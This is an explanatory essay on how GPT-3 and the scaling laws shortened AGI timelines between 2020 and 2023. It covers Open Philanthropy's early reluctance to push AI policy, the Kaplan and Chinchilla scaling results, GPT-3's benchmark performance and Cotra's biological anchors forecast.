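# Shorter AGI timelines after GPT-3 and the case for urgent AI policy action, 2020 to 2023

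## Why AI governance researchers held back from policy advocacy

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a program that writes fluent text. Many people who worried about advanced AI then began to shorten their timelines, and by 2023 a good number of them were pressing governments to act fast. Until then, several of the most influential funders and researchers in the field had advised patience, and most of the reasons they gave did not concern how far off the technology was.

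Forecasters predict dates for different milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work people can do, though the exact definition varies between forecasts. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is as large as that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to include systems that lack many human abilities. One of his examples was AI that speeds up science enormously by reading the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, but is poor at other things. Such a system could arrive well before AGI, so a forecast for one should not be used as a forecast for the other.

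People often summarize a timeline by its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Karnofsky, in *Call to Vigilance* (2021), gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His median of around 2060 doesn't show the chance of more than 10% within 15 years, which may matter more to someone deciding whether to prepare.

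### A small field and its main questions

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used "AI governance" for the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape AI's effects on society. Some of the people working on it were longtermists, who gave great moral weight to how present choices affect the far future. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that there were only around 60 of them. They worked at places such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy's own staff did some of the forecasting, as did small research groups such as AI Impacts. The foundation also funded work at GovAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, so its staff's views on what was worth doing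 were influential.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) why the foundation had no list of policies to push. For some policies, it did not know whether success would be good or bad, which Muehlhauser called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe but might also give the lead in AI to states with lower safety standards. Speeding up AI in general might make politics less zero-sum through faster growth, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards.

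The possibility of doing harm can greatly weaken the case for a grant. Muehlhauser's example is a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 30% chance of achieving nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 10 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 100), at $100,000 each. The grant is still better than nothing, but a funder with a high threshold, as Open Philanthropy had, will pass it over. Open Philanthropy's restraint therefore meant that it judged the expected good too small or too doubtful to compete with other uses of the money, not that it had found regulation would do harm.

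Karnofsky discussed the same difficulty in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021). People in what he called the "caution" frame fear that someone will build powerful AI too hastily, and they want more trust between the major powers and less money going into AI research. People in the "competition" frame care most about who gets there first, and may want to speed up development in countries they consider less authoritarian. Much of the dispute depends on how difficult alignment is, meaning the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers intend. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, others above 95%, and the rest fell everywhere in between. A lobbyist relying on these experts would have had no agreed policy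 to ask for. Karnofsky leaned towards caution himself but would not say how much weight either frame deserved.

### Mistakes that are hard to take back

Several writers warned against choosing a policy and correcting it later, because correction might be difficult or come too late. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), thought that regulating the AI of that time would probably be unhelpful or worse, because it could slow down systems that posed few risks and did real good, or drive research underground or abroad. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), advised against regulating prematurely. He thought the right law at the right time might be very useful, but that nobody yet knew much about how to write it. Clarke worried about policies that would constrain later ones.

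Schubert and Garfinkel's *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017) gives the general form of the argument. It defines option value as the expected value of having a choice available. A person who may never visit Sequoia National Park can still have reason to support a tax for its upkeep, because the chance of a worthwhile visit has some value. Some choices use up option value because they are much harder to undo than to make, like dyeing a white cloth black. The paper defines a decision's reversibility as the reciprocal of the direct cost of going back, so an irreversible decision has a reversibility of zero.

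The main example is a movement with no party allegiance. It can easily become partisan at any time, so in practice it has most of the opportunities open to partisan movements. Once it takes a side, it cannot easily recover its neutrality or the wide range of recruits that neutrality attracts. Staying neutral therefore keeps more options open, which is a reason to delay taking a side while the better choice is uncertain.

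Preserving option value is a reason to wait only if people are uncertain what each course is worth, can expect to learn more, and will still have the opportunity afterwards. Schubert and Garfinkel allowed that option value may count for little if the best opportunities are fleeting, and that a large enough advantage in the new course can outweigh it. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (2023), MichaelA, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, nonetheless described commonly hearing and making a simpler argument, that an action is irreversible and can still be taken later, so it should not be taken now. Short timelines cast doubt on the assumption that it can still be taken later.

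Schubert and Garfinkel made their argument about option value in the context of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which many longtermists came. Their examples were the movement's political neutrality, size and reputation for honesty. Using the argument against AI laws requires a further assumption, that a legislature will find a poor AI statute harder to repair than to pass. That may well be true, but it does not follow from the argument about option value.

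The argument applies much better to reputation. Schubert and Garfinkel observed that a good reputation is easier to destroy than to build, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (2018), added that the first people into a neglected field have an outsized influence on how others see it. For AI, the views of AI researchers mattered most. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that publicity about risk would produce exaggerated press coverage, which would invite premature regulation and so make researchers hostile to the whole subject. Open Philanthropy had requested 35 conversations with them to learn their views, and had held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers it suspected of scepticism had declined to talk. There was therefore some goodwill to lose, and in so small a field a single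 campaigner could lose it for everyone, a problem that Schubert and Garfinkel discussed as the "unilateralist's curse".

In a 2020 essay on what to do in the meantime, Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute argued that any blueprint for controlling AI drawn up many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". He drew an analogy with the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things no one could have planned for, including quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of Truman, Stalin and the American negotiator Bernard Baruch. Dafoe still thought planning was worth doing for what it taught the planners. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance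 research came from the people it trained and the standing and contacts they gained, rather than from its findings.

### Muehlhauser's advice of July 2021

Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* tried to explain why Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to spend money on AI governance as fast as it wished. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 July 2021 as his own view, not the foundation's, and named three bottlenecks that made one another worse. First, there were too few people. He estimated that a few thousand people worldwide would call themselves primarily longtermist, compared with some 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States, and only a handful had the skills for AI governance. Second, the foundation did not know which "intermediate goals" to fund, meaning policies or changes that people could pursue now and expect to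 improve the later outcome of advanced AI. It therefore could not make up for the shortage by paying outsiders, because it could not tell them what to aim at. Third, research might have identified those goals, but it was hard to define useful projects for researchers who did not share the longtermist outlook.

After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because the field now had more veterans.

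He therefore advised people to learn about their own aptitudes, build up skills, and earn credibility "both deserved and perceived" through years of service in governments or companies, so that they would be well placed once it became clearer what to do. He suggested aiming at a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years in which people would make the most important decisions. If one came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years, and that American and Chinese officials, the AI companies with the most computing power and perhaps a few chip firms would make the key choices. He did not argue for these guesses, and he noted that many of the most important decisions might come before crunch time began. The earliest date in his range was less than four years away, so anyone who took a junior government post on his advice could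 not count on being senior by then.

Sam Hilton, who had worked on helping governments make long-term decisions, challenged the claim that nobody knew what to ask for. He replied under the post that hardly anyone had seriously tried to find out. He had seen few lists of candidate goals and few scenario exercises, and when he asked around at the main institutes, people told him that such policy research was not happening. He had not found it hard to identify goals himself, and one of his proposals was to make sure that militaries buying AI had clear lines of responsibility. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of such work had been done in private, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree. He said that even making governments better informed about AI lacked general support, though in some cases the objection was less that it would do harm than that it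 would not matter much. His answer partly concedes Hilton's point, because uncertainty about whether a policy would help or hurt was a strong reason to avoid large measures to slow or speed up AI, but modest measures were opposed partly because their effects would be small.

### Urgency without a request

Two months later, on 14 September 2021, Karnofsky published *Call to Vigilance*, the last in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He declined to end with the usual call to action, because too many questions were open about which actions would help and which would harm. He described his mood as a mixture of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance. He asked readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on, but to take whatever steps were clearly good and otherwise put themselves in a position to act when the time came. He had listed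 some of those steps in the preceding essay: technical research on alignment, research into the open strategic questions, work towards better-intentioned governments, and spreading the ideas to more people. He did not think that even $1 trillion, sent to the right place, would let anyone relax. He offered readers who wanted to do something at once a form where they could leave their details, in case someone needed their skills later.

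Both men were writing more than a year after GPT-3. In a note to his post, Muehlhauser listed GPT-3, OpenAI's research on how performance grows with scale and a draft report on timelines by his colleague Ajeya Cotra among the work he had found most informative since 2015, but he still advised people to build credibility and wait. Karnofsky's forecast of a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI by 2036 did not come from the new results, since he had already put the probability within 20 years at 10% or more in May 2016. He thought a window of that length should count as "urgent" for a philanthropist, yet in the same year he advised against regulation.

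The belief that transformative AI was far off played some part in researchers' restraint. In 2016 Karnofsky listed the remoteness of the technology among his doubts about whether work on it could achieve anything, and in 2020 Muehlhauser acknowledged that transformative AI lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon. A plan to learn first and act later also depends on having enough time, and Clarke remarked that slowly growing a large field of experts looked less promising if transformative AI was near. Still, the main obstacle in both 2021 texts was not knowing which policies to ask for. Shorter timelines do not resolve that uncertainty, but they leave less time to do so, which may make a rough guess worth acting on.

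Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that there had been few obvious ways to intervene early on, so the foundation had funded research, institutions and training, often supporting people who disagreed with one another. This is the organisation's own account in hindsight, but it matches what its staff wrote at the time.

Some people in the field favoured immediate action. In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, Maas (2022) sorted the field's views into 14 named positions and left a fifteenth open for any he had missed. The positions that favour restraint are the "exploratory" view, that people know too little to act safely, and the "network-building" view, that they should cultivate influence for a future crunch time. Others favour regulating at once with future AI in mind, and one favours delaying AGI or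 never building it. Clarke pointed to groups that were already urging governments to keep AI out of nuclear command systems and commenting on the European Union's draft AI law.

AI governance researchers still had few agreed goals after the arguments of 2021. In October and November 2022, MichaelA and MaxRa sent a survey to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about the field, and 107 replied. The questions included how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals. When MichaelA and MaxRa introduced the results the following March in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), they still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck, citing Muehlhauser, who published his own list of policies a month later.

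## What GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed

In 2020, OpenAI published two items on Muehlhauser's list of informative work, GPT-3 and the research on scale. In January, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that the errors of language models shrink in a regular way as developers make the models bigger. In May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which was far bigger than any model in the January experiments. With these results, forecasters could extend a measured curve and ask how much computing power someone would be willing to buy, instead of guessing when researchers would have the next good idea. But the curve measured skill at predicting text, so using it to forecast AGI required further assumptions.

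### How loss falls with scale

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers measure the model's error as "loss", the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. A loss of 1.7, for example, means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 18%.

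Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When a model had enough data and training time, its loss L depended on its number of parameters N as follows:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant fitted to the results, about 8.8 × 10^13. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Loss also followed power laws in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), with an exponent of 0.050. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, the parameter law over six and the data law over a little more than two.

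The exponents are small, so the returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. But the improvement was strikingly regular. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end, and the details of a model's design made little difference. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on books and Wikipedia also fell in step with loss on the kind of web text the models had trained on. A developer could therefore estimate in advance how much a larger budget would reduce the loss.

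Training compute is roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Extra compute can go towards a bigger model or more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27, so most of any extra compute should go into size. They also recommended stopping training well before a model had learned all it could from its data. Loss falls faster with data than with parameters, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model also needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, which favours size.

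The researchers acknowledged that these laws had limits. They had no theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They knew the trends had to level off, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the compute law gave a lower loss than the data law allowed. They took this as a sign that the laws would break down by that scale, though the point could be ten times higher or lower. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They noted that the steady growth of an economy does not show which inventions are behind it, and that a steady fall in loss might likewise hide large changes in what models can do.

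### What GPT-3 could and couldn't do

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The largest, GPT-3, was ten times as large as any earlier model of its type. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. The design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, so the project was largely a test of scale.

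Researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues skipped this training and described the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues. In the "few-shot" version, they also added as many worked examples as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. The model then had to complete a new case. Its parameters did not change, so anything it picked up about the task had to come from the prompt.

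On some tests, GPT-3 beat systems with specialised training. It scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, against a previous best of 68%. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, it scored 71.2%, ahead of a specialised system that could look things up. It answered 65.2% of old SAT analogy questions correctly, compared with 57% for the average college applicant. When about 80 Americans tried to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They were right 86% of the time when the articles came from a deliberately bad model.

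Arithmetic was the clearest example of an ability that appeared as models grew. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80% of three-digit additions right, about 25% of four-digit ones and less than 10% of five-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only about half the time and got less than 10% on every other kind of arithmetic problem. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a one, also looked like failed calculations.

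GPT-3 did poorly on other tests. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On RACE, a reading test taken from English exams for Chinese school students, it scored 46.8% on the high-school questions, while the best specially trained system scored 90%. It could not spell words backwards, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. In longer passages it tended to lose coherence or contradict itself. A software bug had also left some test material in the training data, though the researchers found that this made little difference to most scores.

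GPT-3's loss was close to what the January scaling law predicted. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only a slight deviation. This was the first serious test of the law outside the range in which OpenAI had fitted it.

Early reactions to GPT-3 were mixed. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen later recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the common verdict was "a disappointing paper", with moderate benchmark gains at huge expense. People who used the model were often more impressed. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a GPT-3 workshop, said participants found it remarkable that such abilities came from merely adding parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

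### Chinchilla and the correction of the scaling laws

Other developers followed OpenAI's advice and built bigger models without using more data. By early 2022 the largest had 530 billion parameters and had trained on slightly fewer tokens than GPT-3. DeepMind's largest, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that these models were much too big for the compute used to train them.

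They trained more than 400 models and estimated the best balance in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of data and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

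E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the extra loss from limiting the number of parameters, and the term with D is the extra loss from limiting the training data. Kaplan and colleagues' simple power laws had no irreducible term, so in theory the loss could fall to zero. All three of DeepMind's methods implied that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion, each roughly as C^0.5.

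Ten times the compute of GPT-3 makes the difference between the two laws easy to see:

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in parameters | 10^0.73, or 5.4 times | 10^0.5, or 3.2 times |
| Growth in training tokens | 10^0.27, or 1.9 times | 10^0.5, or 3.2 times |
| Resulting model | about 940 billion parameters, 560 billion tokens | about 160 billion parameters, 3.2 trillion tokens |

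The left-hand column starts from GPT-3 as OpenAI built it. The right-hand column starts from the model that DeepMind's results imply would have made the best use of GPT-3's compute, with about 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, or 20 per parameter. At that ratio, a developer with ten times that compute should have trained a model slightly smaller than GPT-3, on more than ten times as much data as GPT-3 had.

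DeepMind tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on almost all tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied problems, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two large training runs to compare, but they had predicted the result before training Chinchilla.

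The formula shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. With the constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later estimated, Gopher's limited parameters add about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, each adds about 0.08. The total is roughly 0.18 for Gopher and 0.16 for Chinchilla, on top of an irreducible loss of 1.82. Chinchilla's overall loss is therefore only about 1% lower, yet it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, which is one reason to be wary of judging a model's abilities from its loss.

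Besiroglu and colleagues needed new constants because the original ones were wrong. They reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published graph and found that the fitted formula matched them poorly. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit also gives about 20, which strengthens the main conclusion.

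Hoffmann and colleagues attributed OpenAI's different answer to the way it had adjusted the learning rate, the size of each training step, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. OpenAI had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process, and had worked mainly with small models, where these parameters make up a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song applied both choices to DeepMind's formula, they got an exponent for model size of between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out. Changing the learning rate schedule had much less effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*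 (2025) also supported DeepMind's advice.

This history affects how much to trust extrapolation. The broad finding that loss falls smoothly with compute held up. The practical advice was badly wrong for two years because a trend in small models did not hold for large ones, and the industry used a great deal of compute following it. The correction had mixed implications for timelines. Developers could get better models from the compute they already had, but a model of any given size needed more data and compute than people had thought, which matters for forecasts that start from the size of the human brain.

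### Forecasters fall behind

Scores on tests that humans also take were easier to interpret than falling loss, which would not have persuaded many people on its own. In 2022 these scores rose faster than forecasters had expected. The Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had collected predictions from 73 forecasters in 2021. They expected the best score on MMLU, one such test, to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla had scored 67.6%, passing the June 2023 prediction 15 months early. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, random guessing gives 25%, and human experts average about 90%.

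Two Google models added to the surprise in 2022. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that came out in April, beat the average human score on a wide selection of BIG-bench tasks. In the same month, predictions of the date of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved sharply earlier. Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text, followed in June. It solved about 50% of the problems in MATH, which come from school mathematics competitions. Steinhardt's forecasters had expected about 13% by that month.

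These forecasters guessed too low even though they had seen GPT-3 and could read the scaling laws. Their error was a fair reason to suspect that other AI forecasts were also too cautious. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a model can do very well on exam questions and still be unable to carry out a long project.

### From lower loss to AGI

Within months of GPT-3's release, Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that scale might be "the secret of AGI". On this view, intelligence comes from applying simple units and learning methods to varied experience on a large enough scale. Nobody had designed GPT-3 to learn tasks from a handful of examples; the ability had come from more parameters and data. Gwern listed similar cases from image recognition, robotics and game-playing, where problems that seemed to call for clever design had faded as the networks grew.

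Gwern also suggested how predicting text could lead to something like understanding. A network that memorises sums does well early in training. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorise, so a part of the network that can add will eventually make better predictions in less space. With enough varied text, the same pressure should favour general methods over tricks in many other subjects. The arithmetic results fit this account, though they don't prove it.

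Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and thought models with trillions of parameters were within reach for $10 million to $100 million, small sums for a government or a large company. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by around 100 billion parameters, and admitted to being surprised when they didn't. Gwern also harshly criticised AI researchers, arguing that they had no coherent account of how progress happens and would make the same reassuring statements whether the hypothesis was true or false. For a reader who accepted this, the long timelines of many experts were no longer reassuring. Gwern gave no date for AGI, however, and doubted that many organisations would change course because of GPT-3. That last prediction was too cautious, as at least four larger models existed within two years.

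OpenAI and DeepMind had measured how loss changes with parameters, data and compute, and how a few dozen test scores change with model size. The claim that scaling would lead to AGI also required assuming that the loss would keep falling far beyond the tested range, that lower loss would bring the missing abilities, and that developers would not run out of data or money first. GPT-3 supported the assumption about loss quite well, but the evidence about abilities was weaker. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a post that projected GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models, warned that such projections cannot be derived directly from the scaling laws, because the benchmarks test something other than next-token prediction. Gwern likewise conceded that nobody knew which abilities would come with each further drop in loss. If two-digit addition could appear rather suddenly while the loss fell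 smoothly, other abilities might arrive sooner than expected, or not at all.

Some sceptics thought the gains were already running out. Shortly before GPT-3, researchers noted that doubling the size of a model had improved the best LAMBADA score by only 1.5%, and concluded that adding more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the record by 18 points. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* made a subtler objection, disputing the argument that continued loss scaling would lead to AGI. It predicted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would more often produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but reasoning would remain a weak point and little would come of it. At most, the post argued, such models might one day be components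 of an AGI.

GPT-3's developers also had doubts, and Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They argued that next-token prediction treats every token as equally important and gives a model no experience of the physical world, and that a useful assistant also has to take actions towards a goal. They expected developers to need other methods as well, and suggested learning from human preferences, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and training on images as well as text.

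By late 2026, the prediction that larger models would be no smarter than GPT-3 has clearly failed. AI systems now prove decades-old mathematical conjectures and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers achieved this by scaling up text prediction and then adding human feedback, reinforcement learning, images and tools, much as Brown and colleagues had proposed. Gwern was right that simple methods would achieve a great deal with enough compute, and that most experts were underrating them. The narrower claim that text prediction alone would be enough has less support. The scaling laws could not have settled either claim in 2020.

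The scaling laws did not give a date for transformative AI, because they relate loss to compute rather than to time. Forecasting a date also required estimating how much compute transformative AI would need and when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, whom Kaplan and colleagues thanked for feedback on their drafts, attempted this later in 2020.

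## From training compute to a date: the biological anchors model and its revision

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the human brain and its evolution as rough guides to how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, then estimates when a developer could afford that much. Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, counted AI as transformative if its effect was on the scale of raising world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

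Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, finishing about a month after GPT-3 came out. The draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's official view. It was over 200 pages long, according to Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. When Cotra released it in September 2020, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share its charts on social media.

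### How much compute transformative AI might need

Cotra's central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. She assumed that engineers would design somewhat less efficient systems than evolution had, so an AI model able to transform the economy would need about 10^16 FLOP per second.

She then estimated the number of parameters. Neural networks of the time did 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they ran, and a network working at human speed might run anywhere from once every ten seconds to ten times a second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had.

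The cost of training such a network is:

Training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the network performs per second of experience, and D is the number of data points it has to learn from. Cotra expected D to grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, an exponent she based largely on OpenAI's scaling laws. H, the "effective horizon length", is the number of seconds of experience that go into each data point. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback about once a second. If a network has to learn a skill whose results only show after a year, each data point requires a year of experience.

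Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. H might be long because transformative work may depend on learning complicated new skills efficiently, an ability that evolution refined over whole human generations. But it might be short because people can reward steps they know will help later, and developers can break long tasks into short pieces of reasoning. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota, for example, trained with a horizon of only two minutes but beat strong players in games lasting about 20 minutes, because its quick reactions made up for mediocre strategy.

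She therefore used three versions of the brain-sized network, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three other anchors:

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Long horizon, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
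| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied the result by 1,000, partly because AI systems needed far more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read the text GPT-3 was trained on. She doubted this anchor because it implied that transformative AI was already almost within reach. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of about $1 million. She thought that if a few hundred times as much compute were enough for transformative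 AI, some company would probably have built it already. She ruled out compute requirements below AlphaStar's and gave less probability to those up to 10^27 FLOP, which raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to the 10^28 in the table.

Cotra tested the genome anchor in a similar way. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on this hypothesis somebody could train a mouse-scale network to pick up new video games for about $2 million, but nobody had done so. The evolution anchor multiplies about 10^16 seconds of animal evolution by 10^21 creatures, each doing about as much computation as a tiny worm. She thought AI developers could probably do better than that, and gave a 90% chance that this much compute or less would be enough even with the methods of 2020.

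The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. The weights are her personal judgements, and she expected others to dispute them. The middle of the combined distribution falls roughly in the medium-horizon range.

### Finding the date

Cotra next projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the amount a developer would spend on one training run. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double about every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result at about the same pace.

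A simplified version of the medium-horizon path shows how these numbers lead to a date. Her median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is roughly the product of 10^16 operations a second, 32,000 seconds per data point and 100 trillion data points. At 2020 prices the training run would cost $3 × 10^17, thousands of times the world's annual output. But the two trends together divide the cost by four every two and a half years, or by about 17 million over 30 years. It would fall to about $290 billion in 2045, $18 billion in 2050 and $1 billion in 2055. A company willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on one run could therefore afford it by about 2050.

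On the short-horizon path, the cost falls to $24 billion in 2035. The two paths differ only in how much experience goes into each data point, and that difference moves the date by about 15 years.

Cotra did the calculation with whole probability distributions and assumed that if none of the anchors held, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Her median estimate was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. She reported the 2036 figure to check Karnofsky's 2016 claim that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 10%. The 2020 report therefore supported what Open Philanthropy's leadership already believed, and it did little to shorten the foundation's timelines.

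### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the approach in 2021. He did not think the brain or evolution was much of a guide to how much compute AI would need, and he expected new ideas to make the calculation irrelevant. A steady trend in efficiency does not describe a change like the invention of the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could in 1920. He argued that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so Cotra's date was likely to be too late.

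Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make about how developers would build transformative AI and how directly a compute estimate should determine timelines. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but still found the method useful for setting limits on the plausible dates. This is a fair answer to the charge of false precision, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's point that the error probably ran in one direction.

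The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report, for all its detail, depended on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long-running fall in the price of computing) would continue. If it did, somebody could eventually afford almost any computation, including a rerun of animal evolution. Nostalgebraist also mentioned in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on very little research.

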